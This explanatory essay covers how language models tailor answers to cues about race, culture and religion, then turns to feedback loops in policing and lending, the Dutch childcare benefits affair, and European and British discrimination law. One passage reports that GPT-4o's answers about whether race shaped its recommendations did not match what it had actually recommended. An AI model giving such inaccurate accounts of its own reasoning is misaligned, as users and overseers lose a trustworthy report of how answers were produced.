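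Researchers measure how a cue affects a model's answer by repeating a request many times and changing only the cue. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The simulated users asked for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some stated their race, some mentioned interests or organisations associated with a racial group, some wrote in a dialect, and some gave no cue. The researchers then looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

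That share rose considerably when Black, Hispanic and Asian users stated their race. Mentioning an interest associated with their race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had a minimal one. The models also gave different reasons to users with the same transport needs. They described neighbourhoods as accessible by subway and bus to users who wrote in a dialect associated with Black Americans, and as accessible by car to those who wrote in one associated with Asian Americans.

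After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the user's race had influenced it. When it answered yes, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 35.6% Black on average. When it answered no, they were still 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% when users gave no cue. A model's reply to such a question is newly generated text, not a record of how it produced the recommendations, so a user can't rely on it.

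A model's recommendations can suit one group better than others even when users reveal nothing about themselves. Whether or not white users revealed their race, GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were about 39% white, so its default already suited them. Other users had to say more about themselves to change their recommendations, but stating their race could also narrow their choice. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities.

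A name alone can change a chatbot's suggestions about food, clothing and rituals. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) put 900 names from 30 cultures into the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, then measured how often its suggestions became specific to the culture associated with the name. The effect was strongest for Korean, Russian, Indian and Japanese names.

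*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) made dialect a prominent cue in this research. Tonneau and colleagues later tested whether dialect and three other cues lead models to the same conclusions. The cue was a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "Black male". They used 14.8 million prompts and three models, GPT-5.2, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Simulated users in the United States asked whether to see a doctor, whether their employer was breaking the law, or what salary to request, and the right answer never depended on race.

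First names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and at least one favoured white users. An audit that used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time.

The cues also differed in how clearly they indicated race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the race of users with Black cues, it answered "Black" for 99% of users when the cue was an explicit label, 9% to 36% when it was a name, and fewer than 2% when it was earlier conversations. When it inferred that a user was Black rather than white, it suggested a starting salary about $1,200 higher for the same job. A racial inference therefore doesn't always disadvantage the minority, but it still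 changes an answer that should stay the same.

Some effects of dialect and stated race persist in a model from the GPT-5 series, while names had little effect on these questions. This doesn't contradict the findings of Pawar and colleagues, who asked for open suggestions about food and clothing. Such requests leave far more room for culture to affect the answer than a yes or no question about overtime pay. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise found that conclusions depend on the cue. According to the paper, very explicit cues may overstate how much a model adapts in ordinary use, because conversation histories written by real people gave different results.

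Models that process images can infer a person's culture from the surroundings. In *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers asked models for the cultural identity of the same people shown alone and in religious settings. The answers matched only 32% to 45% of the time. A model that labels a man Muslim because he is standing in a mosque commits the ecological fallacy in the broad sense.

### Answering as a person from a given country

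Some developers and researchers supply the cue on purpose, by telling a model to answer as a person from Egypt or Mexico would. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested such instructions with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They covered 13 countries and used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. For each question, they calculated how far the model's answer was from the answers people in the country had given, on a scale from 0 to 1:

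| Model | No country, in English | "The user is from there" | "Answer as a person from there" | "Predict a person from there" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Telling a model to answer as a person from a given country reduced the gap between its answers and those of people there by 6% to 16%. Asking it to predict how people there would answer worked better for every model except Claude, and reduced the gap by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Asking the question in another language without naming a country moved three of the four models slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language. The gains were largest on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust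 in institutions remained difficult.

The measure doesn't test whether a model recognizes that individuals in a country differ. The researchers collected one answer for each combination of question, country, model and instruction, and compared it with the answers of a whole population. If 60% of people in a country say yes and 40% say no, "yes" is 0.4 away from the population's answers and "no" is 0.6 away. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets the best possible score on that question, although it never gives the answer of the other 40%.

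These results therefore don't show whether a model can reproduce the differences within a country, which account for most of the variation in people's values. Wang and colleagues found that models gave a narrow range of answers for American groups. This suggests that a model would make a country's people look too alike, though they tested older models and no other countries. The forecast that best matches a survey is also of limited use in a conversation with one Egyptian, who can give her own opinion.

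Personas have another weakness as a guide to a culture. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found that a model told to play someone from a country gives different advice about personal relationships from a model writing in that country's language. A developer who takes either model's answer as the advice people there would give a friend has to explain why the other is wrong.

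### The same request with and without religion

In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) tested how mentioning religion affects financial advice. In 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails in which a financial adviser recommends shares, a house or life insurance to a client. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. The study collected 432 emails.

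When the request mentioned no religion, the emails didn't either. When it gave only the adviser's religion, the emails appealed to that religion in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, model and product, although nobody had said what the client believed. Overall, 82% to 88% of emails contained religious language, but this figure is weaker evidence of unfounded assumptions because the request named a religion in 15 of the 16 pairings, and a model could reasonably treat that as a hint to use it. The researchers studied the wording of the advice, not whether its substance changed.

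Models can also leave religion out when people think it matters. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) examined questions about grief, forgiveness, marriage and family obligations. Human raters rated religion as more relevant to these questions than the models did, especially for relationships and family. The paper suggests that a model could mention religious support as one possibility or ask whether the user wants advice from that perspective.

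An invented example shows how a chatbot could do this. A woman in Leeds writes that her father can no longer live alone and that she has an offer of a better job in London. She asks whether she should take it. In a second version of the message, she adds that she usually visits him after Friday prayers. The chatbot might include any of the following in its answer:

| Part of the answer | What it rests on |
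|---|---|
| British rules on leave for carers | A fact about the place |
| The salary in pounds and the train times to London | A fact about the place |
| A question about who would visit her father on Fridays | What she wrote about herself |
| A warning that she would feel guilty for neglecting a religious duty | An assumption about Muslims |
| No mention of care homes, because her family would refuse one | An assumption about Muslims |

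The first two parts should be the same in both versions, because they would also be right for a neighbour of another religion. The third uses the new sentence without assuming anything about her beliefs. The last two may be true of many Muslim families, but she hasn't said they are true of hers. Leaving out care homes could do more harm than the warning, because she can object to the warning but may never notice the missing option.

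If the chatbot had only her name to go on, it would have to guess both her religion and what she wants. Suppose 80% of women with her name are Muslim, half of those would like religious guidance on such a question, and none of the others would. Religious guidance would then suit 40 out of 100 women with that name. The chatbot could find out whether she wants it by asking her in one sentence.

Knowing a user's religion doesn't ensure equal treatment either. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports persistent asymmetries in how models answer people who are thinking of changing their religion. In one example, GPT 5.4 reassured a Hindu drawn to Sikhism that exploring another faith need not be a betrayal. In another, a model asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions as thoroughly as they had practised regular Catholicism. The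 models had these users' religions right, so any unfairness lay in how they treated different religions.

### When adapting helps and whether users want it

A model has good reason to adapt to a user's country when the facts differ between countries. The woman in Leeds needs British employment law, and a recipe is easier to follow in familiar units. Religion can matter too, if the user brings it up. Islamic finance prohibits interest, so a Muslim who wants to follow that rule needs to hear about other ways to finance a home.

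Models are poor at even the simplest part of adapting to a user's country, which is using the local currency and units. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, created 4,992 conversations set in ten countries. Most of the conversations tested whether models would do this when answering questions about pictures. The researchers chose units because these are standardised within a country, unlike cultural norms. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

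With a single cue, such as the name of a local shop, the best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time. With two cues, it was almost always right. But the models' use of local units improved much more slowly as cues were added. They did far better when told to work out the user's background before answering, and the larger models nearly closed the gap between identifying the country and using its units. Without any cue, several models guessed that the user was American, yet they mostly answered in metric units. A model can therefore associate a user with a country and still fail to give the facts that apply there.

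Kantharuban and colleagues also give reasons to take identity into account. A model that ignores it better serves people who fit its defaults, and some users want their background to count. But they object to a model deciding from a hint whether identity should count. Like Neplenbroek and colleagues, they argue that users should know when a model has inferred their identity and should control whether it affects the answers.

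There is less evidence on what users want. The ratings in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* show that people consider religion relevant to many family questions, but don't show that they want a chatbot to guess their own religion. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used personalised models over time, but it instructed the models to use the information provided and not to speculate about other traits. It identifies the effect of inferred traits on users as an important gap. Support for adapting to what people say about themselves is therefore not support for adapting to what a model guesses about them.

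### What OpenAI's rules say about indirect cues

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows them to act on indirect cues within limits. It gives every instruction a level of authority. A model may set aside instructions at the lowest level, called guidelines, because of "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A model may not override any higher-level principle to personalise its answers or adapt them to a place, except where a local law requires it.

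The document also tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. For the woman in Leeds, this would favour asking what she and her father want over inferring it from her prayers. Users can more easily notice and correct a wrong guess about units, so there is less reason to ask about units first.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and its 2025 version acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully follow it.

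## How decisions by group produce the data that confirm them

Decisions based on a group statistic can make that statistic wrong. If a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from, the decisions and the data form a feedback loop. Inspections, refusals and people's own choices can each produce such a loop.

### Inspectors find offences where they look

Suppose that 10% of the restaurants in each of two districts break a hygiene rule. The inspectorate starts with 60 recorded offences in the first district and 40 in the second, perhaps because an earlier inspector lived near the first. In each round, it makes all 100 of its visits in the district with more recorded offences and finds 10 more. After ten rounds, the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district's share of recorded offences has risen from 60% to 80%, although restaurants in both districts break the rule at the same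 rate.

Every new entry in the records is true, but it is a mistake to treat the number of offences found as the rate of offences committed. Dividing by the number of visits would give the right rate for the first district, 100 offences in 1,000 visits. The second district had no visits during these rounds, so there is no rate from it to compare.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a less extreme rule. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to forecast where police should patrol. In their model, one officer visits one of two districts each day, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of past records. The records work like balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball, visits the district of that colour and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit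 uncovers a crime.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the share of visits settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, that distribution has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The original imbalance therefore tends to persist instead of growing, and the system does not correct it toward an even split.

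If the crime rates of two districts differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the police visits, but this can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. If both districts start with 50 records and their counts grow at the average pace, it takes about 150,000 recorded crimes before the 11% district gets even two thirds of the visits.

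This happens faster when the differences between groups are larger and old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every record a 1% chance of being dropped each day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the busier district, but within 1,000 days the simulated patrols were spending all their time there.

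Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If the software weights these reports the same as crimes officers discover, the paper's formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland district, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which the paper calls doubtful.

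Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the crimes that police discover. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The remaining counts are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × the crime rate in the first district and 0.1 × 0.9 × the crime rate in the second, so the effect of the patrols cancels out. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, this made the forecasts fluctuate around the right ratio.

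The correction works only if every district has some chance of a visit. It would not help the restaurant inspectors, who spend all their time in one district and so would have to discard everything they find. It also can't remove bias in how the visits are conducted, for instance if officers search people more thoroughly in one district than in the other.

### People who never get a chance to prove the rule wrong

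Refusals produce a different kind of gap in the data. Ensign and colleagues point out that a hiring system gets feedback only on the people it hired. Likewise, a lender learns whether a borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have.

The lender that earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €1,000 on each default breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. Suppose it makes 50 trial loans in each of 100 districts, and the true default rate is 6% in all of them. In about 18 of the districts, bad luck alone will produce five or more defaults, a rate of at least 10%. If the lender then stops lending in those districts, it will never collect the data that would show its mistake.

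The opposite mistake corrects itself. If a district with a true default rate of 12% has unusually few defaults at first, the lender keeps lending there and its losses grow. Errors against a group therefore tend to last longer than errors in its favour, even if the lender has no prejudice.

The refusals also deny residents the remedy that partial pooling offers, because someone whom every lender refuses can't build a record. Another lender with a different rule can break the loop by lending to these people and sharing the results. The first lender can also break it by approving a few applicants whom its rule would reject, though it will lose money on them if the rule is right.

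### When effort stops paying

The people being judged may also change their behaviour. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a model in which employers' beliefs about a group cause the behaviour that confirms them. Unlike in Phelps's model of hiring, the groups start out identical and the test is equally accurate for both.

Workers belong to group W or group B. Before they meet an employer, they decide whether to pay for training that qualifies them for a better job. The cost varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups. The employer can't see who is qualified, only each worker's group and test result. It promotes workers whose result meets a standard. The smaller the share of a group it believes to be qualified, the higher the standard it sets for that group.

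Training is worth its cost only if it raises the chance of promotion enough. The share of a group that qualifies is therefore

$$\pi=G\big(w\,[F_u(s)-F_q(s)]\big).$$

Here $w$ is the value of promotion to a worker, $s$ is the standard, and $F_u(s)$ and $F_q(s)$ are the chances that an unqualified worker and a qualified worker, respectively, fall below it. The expression inside $G$ is the benefit of training, and $G$ gives the share of workers whose training costs no more than this benefit. Because $s$ depends on what employers believe about $\pi$, more than one value of $\pi$ can satisfy the equation.

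In an invented example, qualified workers get a clear pass on the test 30% of the time, and unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. A bad promotion costs the employer four times what a good one earns. Training costs are spread evenly between zero and the value of a promotion.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe is qualified | 80% | 30% |
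| What employers do with an unclear result | Promote | Refuse |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Increase in the chance due to training | 80 points | 30 points |
| Share that trains | 80% | 30% |

Both beliefs turn out to be correct. Among 100 members of group B, 21 qualified and 14 unqualified workers get an unclear result, so promoting them all would lose the employer money. But 70% of the qualified members of group B miss a promotion that an equally qualified member of group W with the same result would get. One employer acting alone can't change this, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

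The result depends on the assumptions that workers know the standard they face and train only to get promoted, that pay for each job is fixed, and that employers' beliefs match what they observe. The model proves that a gap between identical groups can sustain itself, but not that any actual gap arose this way. The same logic could apply to decisions based on place. If lenders turn down everyone in a district, a resident has less to gain from a clean credit record, though paying bills on time has other advantages.

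Coate and Loury wrote the paper to find out whether affirmative action would end the stereotype. They modelled affirmative action as a rule that employers must promote both groups at the same rate. The rule sometimes ends the stereotype, but employers who keep their low opinion of group B can also comply by lowering the standard for group B. They may lower it so far that its members expect promotion without training, so fewer of them train.

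In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) produced statistical discrimination in simple laboratory markets with firms and workers. Subsidies for hiring the disadvantaged workers practically eliminated the discrimination, but only while the subsidies lasted. This supports the idea that incentives matter, but it doesn't measure how often such self-confirming loops occur in real labour markets.

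### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a learning system used nationality to select whose benefits to check more closely. The state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks later, so parents may have to pay money back. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, especially after a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names.

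*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a self-learning risk model that the office used from 2013. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing why the model had picked them. A check could delay payment, and parents often had to send in evidence.

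One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, though never enough on its own to trigger a check. The authority could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said that the benefits office had used it since 2013. In 2017 the tax authority had denied using nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits office conceded in 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

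Nationality is somewhat relevant to who may claim, because foreigners need a right to live in the country. But the indicator put a German registered in Utrecht, who was entitled to the benefit, in the same category as someone without a residence permit. The authority pointed out that combining nationality with registration or a permit would have predicted entitlement better. The office thus used a group's risk where it could have used facts about the individual, which is the ecological fallacy in the broad sense.

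The office also used nationality outside the model. In January 2014, after a tip about fraud, it retrieved the details of every Ghanaian national who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. Its own quick scan found no link between nationality and abuse.

The authority concluded that the indicator and the use of nationality in fraud investigations were unlawful and discriminated by nationality, but it did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, later analysed whom the office's procedures had affected. Nextens, a Dutch tax publication, reports that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be seen as potential fraudsters, and that the tax authority would have to disprove discrimination in each complaint.

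The model may also have been caught in a feedback loop, but this is less certain. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop", which would require the model's decisions to have shaped its own training examples. Suppose that 10% of applications contain errors among both Dutch and foreign applicants, and that staff check a random tenth of the Dutch applications and a random half of the foreign ones. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, the error rate in the training data will be 1% for Dutch applicants and 5% for foreign applicants. If they use only the checked applications, it will be 10% for both.

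The authority's account of the training is compatible with such a loop but doesn't prove it. The office dropped the nationality indicator in 2018 after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, which is some evidence against a runaway loop. The office attributed this change to better information for parents and a better application form, but other indicators correlated with nationality may also have provided the same information.

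Sombetzki writes in *How and why algorithms discriminate* that suspicion based on the risk indicators was enough for the authorities to penalise families, but according to the data protection authority, a high score from the model led to a manual check. Much of the harm came afterwards, when the office treated parents as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back. The national ombudsman had already called its approach disproportionately harsh in 2017.

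About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). This figure covers the whole affair, so it doesn't measure how many people the model wrongly selected. The recognised victims received a little over €40,000 on average. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had asked for further damages, for example because they had lost a house or a job, and 3,300 had received them. The government has set aside €11.7 billion for the whole operation, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*.

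The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of the two main routes to further damages was handling about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needed to handle at least 675. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October to clarify the steps and deadlines.

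The number of victims is in dispute. Sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry answered that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim any money.

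### Could language models entrench stereotypes in the same way?

Experiments that change only a name, a dialect or a stated religion have measured how such cues alter a language model's answers. A feedback loop would also require those answers to change what people believe and write, or to become training data for later models. The experiments did not test either step, so they alone cannot establish that such a loop exists.

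Suppose again that a model always writes about obedient children because 70% of the passages about family life describe them. If the next training set is half old passages and half the model's, the share that describes obedient children rises to 85%. If the developer repeats this, it rises to 92.5%. A model that reproduced the original frequencies would leave the share at 70% on average.

So this loop occurs only if a model's answers are more uniform than the text it was trained on. Wang and colleagues found that models from 2023 gave less varied answers than members of American groups did. But the size of any effect also depends on how much model-written text gets into later training sets and how much of it developers filter out. As a counterpart to the correction for police patrols, developers could give such text less weight, but only if they can recognise it.

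The effect of such stories on users' beliefs is harder to predict. Someone who asks for ten stories about families in a country, and finds obedient children in all of them, may conclude that children there are obedient, or may believe the stories no more than any other fiction. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users to receive either uniform or varied stories and asking them some weeks later how much they think families in that country differ.

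Leaving out information could have a similar effect to refusing loans. If a chatbot omits care homes from its advice to women it takes to be Muslim, fewer of them may ask about care homes. If a developer then trains the next model on those conversations, the data would contain little sign of interest, even if many of the women would have considered a care home had the chatbot mentioned one.

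## What European and British law forbids

European and British law allows a lender, an insurer or a public office to use place or culture parameters unless they unlawfully disadvantage people of a certain ethnic origin or religion. Rules on data, credit and AI set further limits. The main European text is Directive 2000/43, the Race Equality Directive, which EU member states implement through national laws. In Great Britain the main statute is the Equality Act 2010.

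EU law protects ethnic origin more widely than religion. Directive 2000/43 covers work, education, healthcare, social security and the supply of goods and services, including housing. Directive 2000/78, which covers religion, applies only to employment and training. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending that protection to services, but member states have never given the proposal the unanimous support it needs. A motor insurer that charged Muslims more than Christians might therefore break national law without breaking either directive. Britain's Equality Act covers both religion and race in services. It also treats nationality as part of race, while Directive 2000/43 does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality.

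### What a complainant has to show

Under the directive, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated worse, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow the complainant to use an imaginary comparator, such as an applicant with the same income and debts but a different origin. Section 13 of the Equality Act is similar, and section 23 requires that the two people's circumstances not differ materially.

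Apart from narrow exceptions, a company can't justify direct discrimination by ethnic origin, even with accurate statistics. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took the same position on sex in its 2011 Test-Achats ruling, when it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if reliable data showed different risks.

A company can justify indirect discrimination, but the complainant first has to show a particular disadvantage. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender refuses all 1,000 who live in districts with high default rates. Of those 1,000, 600 belong to an ethnic minority, as do 900 of the other 9,000. The rule excludes 600 of 1,500 minority applicants, or 40%, compared with 400 of 8,500 others, or about 5%. That is a particular disadvantage, even though most minority applicants pass and the rule also excludes 400 people outside the minority.

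The lender must then show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding losses is a legitimate aim. But the rule is appropriate only if the district's default rate helps to predict who will repay, and it is not necessary if checking incomes would work as well. Under section 19, the British test is whether the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

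In Essop v Home Office (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that complainants don't have to explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage. Older civil servants and those from ethnic minorities had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The ruling matters for learned models because outsiders can often measure a disparity without being able to trace it through the model.

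Once a complainant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, Article 8 of the directive requires the other side to prove that there was none. Section 136 of the Equality Act works in much the same way. In the 1989 Danfoss case on equal pay, the CJEU placed the burden of proof on an employer whose pay system was completely opaque, once figures showed that women earned less on average. A lender that can't explain its own score could face the same burden.

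### Electricity meters out of reach

The leading case on judging a district by its residents is the CJEU's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), which came from the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district there. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ put every meter in the district on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's property. Nikolova suspected that the company was overcharging her but couldn't read her meter to check.

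CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. It treated every customer in the district as a possible thief because some had stolen electricity, which is the ecological fallacy in its broad sense. The company offered no expert evidence of the scale of the theft and told the Bulgarian court that it was common knowledge. The court had also read press reports of meters that the company could read remotely and that would alert it to tampering.

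The Bulgarian court had taken Nikolova to be Roma, but she told the CJEU that she was not (McCrudden 2016, *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*). The CJEU held that she could still rely on the directive, because it also protects people who suffer the same treatment as the targeted group without belonging to it. McCrudden calls this relatively uncontroversial when a company treats one person worse because of another's ethnicity, but asks how much more widely the principle applies. Since 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has given a similar right to complain of indirect discrimination to people outside a protected group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage.

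The CJEU left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Under its ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-83/14 / Judgment* (2015), the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise it was in principle likely to be indirect discrimination. CHEZ could then justify the practice only if no less restrictive method would work and the harm to residents, including the stigma, was not excessive.

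The same ruling defines a neutral criterion as one that differs from the protected characteristic and is "not equivalent" to it, so a company can't turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination by using an exact proxy.

### A car buyer born in Bosnia

The CJEU took a narrower view in Jyske Finans in 2017. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his Danish-born partner for a loan to buy a used car. The lender asked him, but not his partner, for a copy of his passport or residence permit as extra proof of identity, because his driving licence gave a birthplace outside the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. The lender said it was following rules against money laundering.

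The CJEU found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions, and that country of birth alone can't establish it. A state may have more than one ethnic group, as Bosnia does with its Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats.

This is right as a claim about individuals. A birthplace doesn't settle someone's ethnicity, and it would be a fallacy to treat it as though it did. But a birthplace outside Europe can still be strong evidence that a person is not ethnically Danish, and a lender can disadvantage minorities without knowing which minority each customer belongs to. In *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, De Vries and Ganty (2026) object that a single feature, such as a surname or skin colour, can be the only reason someone is treated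 worse. They call requiring several factors a significant loophole.

In Britain, the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality and national origins, so a lender with the same rule would find it harder to argue that race was not involved.

### The Danish housing rule

Under Denmark's public housing law, the origin of an area's residents helps determine what happens to their homes. An estate of at least 1,000 people is a "vulnerable area" if it fails at least two of four tests, on employment, education, crime and income. If more than half its residents are also "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries", it is a "parallel society", a category formerly called "ghetto". After five years in that category, it becomes a "transformation area" and must reduce its public family housing to at most 40% of all homes by 2030. Landlords can do this by demolishing, selling or converting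 buildings, and many tenants lose their leases.

"Non-Western" covers every country outside the EU except the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few small or neighbouring European states. A person born in Denmark, even a Danish citizen, can count as a non-Western descendant, but normally not if either parent was both born in Denmark and a Danish citizen. The CJEU's *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (2025) records that all eleven tenants who sued over the Mjølnerparken estate in Copenhagen were Danish citizens.

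The Danish government relied on Jyske Finans. In a reply to the tenants, the Ministry of Transport and Housing (2020) pointed out that the category includes more than half the world's population, and argued that a person's birthplace, or a parent's, doesn't establish an ethnic origin. Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU, disagreed. As *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* explains, she thought the group was united by the legislature's perception that its members lacked the characteristics of Westerners, rather than by a shared ethnicity.

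In Slagelse, decided on 18 December 2025, the CJEU kept the rule that one factor is not enough to establish ethnic origin, but found that the Danish criterion combines several: a person's birthplace, the parents' birthplaces and nationalities, and a list of countries. It held that a criterion can be based on ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups. Otherwise a state could escape the directive by treating several minorities badly at once.

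The CJEU chose tenants in vulnerable areas for the comparison. These areas fail at least two of the same social tests but have fewer non-Western residents, and their tenants don't face the same risk of losing their homes. The higher risk can itself be less favourable treatment, whatever the tenant's origin and whether or not the landlord later uses origin to choose which leases to end. On the Slagelse estate, the criteria for staying were income and a recent record free of crime.

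This amounts to direct discrimination if ethnic origin was decisive when parliament adopted the rule. The CJEU left that question to the Danish courts, which may consult the law's preparatory documents. If they find no direct discrimination, they must examine whether the rule discriminates indirectly, which it can do even if the disadvantage doesn't fall on a single ethnic group.

Integration can be a legitimate aim for a rule about people from outside the EU, but the courts must check whether Denmark pursues it consistently. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) notes as a difficulty that the duty to reduce housing does not apply to vulnerable areas with similar social problems. The courts must also weigh the right to respect for one's home. Atalay (2026), in *When Context Disappears*, fears that accepting integration as an aim will let governments use housing policy against minorities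 if they can show the measures are proportionate.

### Denmark's Supreme Court calls the criterion neutral

On 23 November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled against seven households from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør. Their landlord, Boliggården, had ended 91 leases in January 2020 to rebuild the flats. The estate had been on the government's list for little more than a year, so the law did not yet compel a reduction, but Boliggården wanted to keep the estate from becoming what was then called a "hard ghetto". The landlord's lawyer said Boliggården didn't know which tenants counted as non-Western.

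The judges reasoned that the law divides people into two groups, each containing many ethnic origins, and that people of the same origin can be in either. According to Freedom Bunker's *EU Judges Said It Might Be Racist* (2026), they concluded that the category is "a neutral criterion". An ethnic Chinese family from Canada, for example, counts as Western, while one from China does not. The Straits Times' *Denmark's top court backs 'ghetto law' evictions* (2026) reports that the judges also found that even if the landlord had aimed to reduce the non-Western share to 50%, this would not have been direct discrimination, because the criterion was lawful.

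The Supreme Court also found no indirect discrimination, because neither statistics nor concrete information about the residents showed a particular disadvantage for any ethnic origin. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which campaigns against the law, reports in *Evidence Suggests Evictions in a Danish Neighborhood were Racially Biased* that 66% of those given notice were non-Western, compared with 54.6% of all residents. If so, a non-Western resident was about 1.6 times as likely as a Western one to get notice. But the court had decided that "non-Western" was not an ethnic category, so figures about that category could not prove an ethnic disadvantage.

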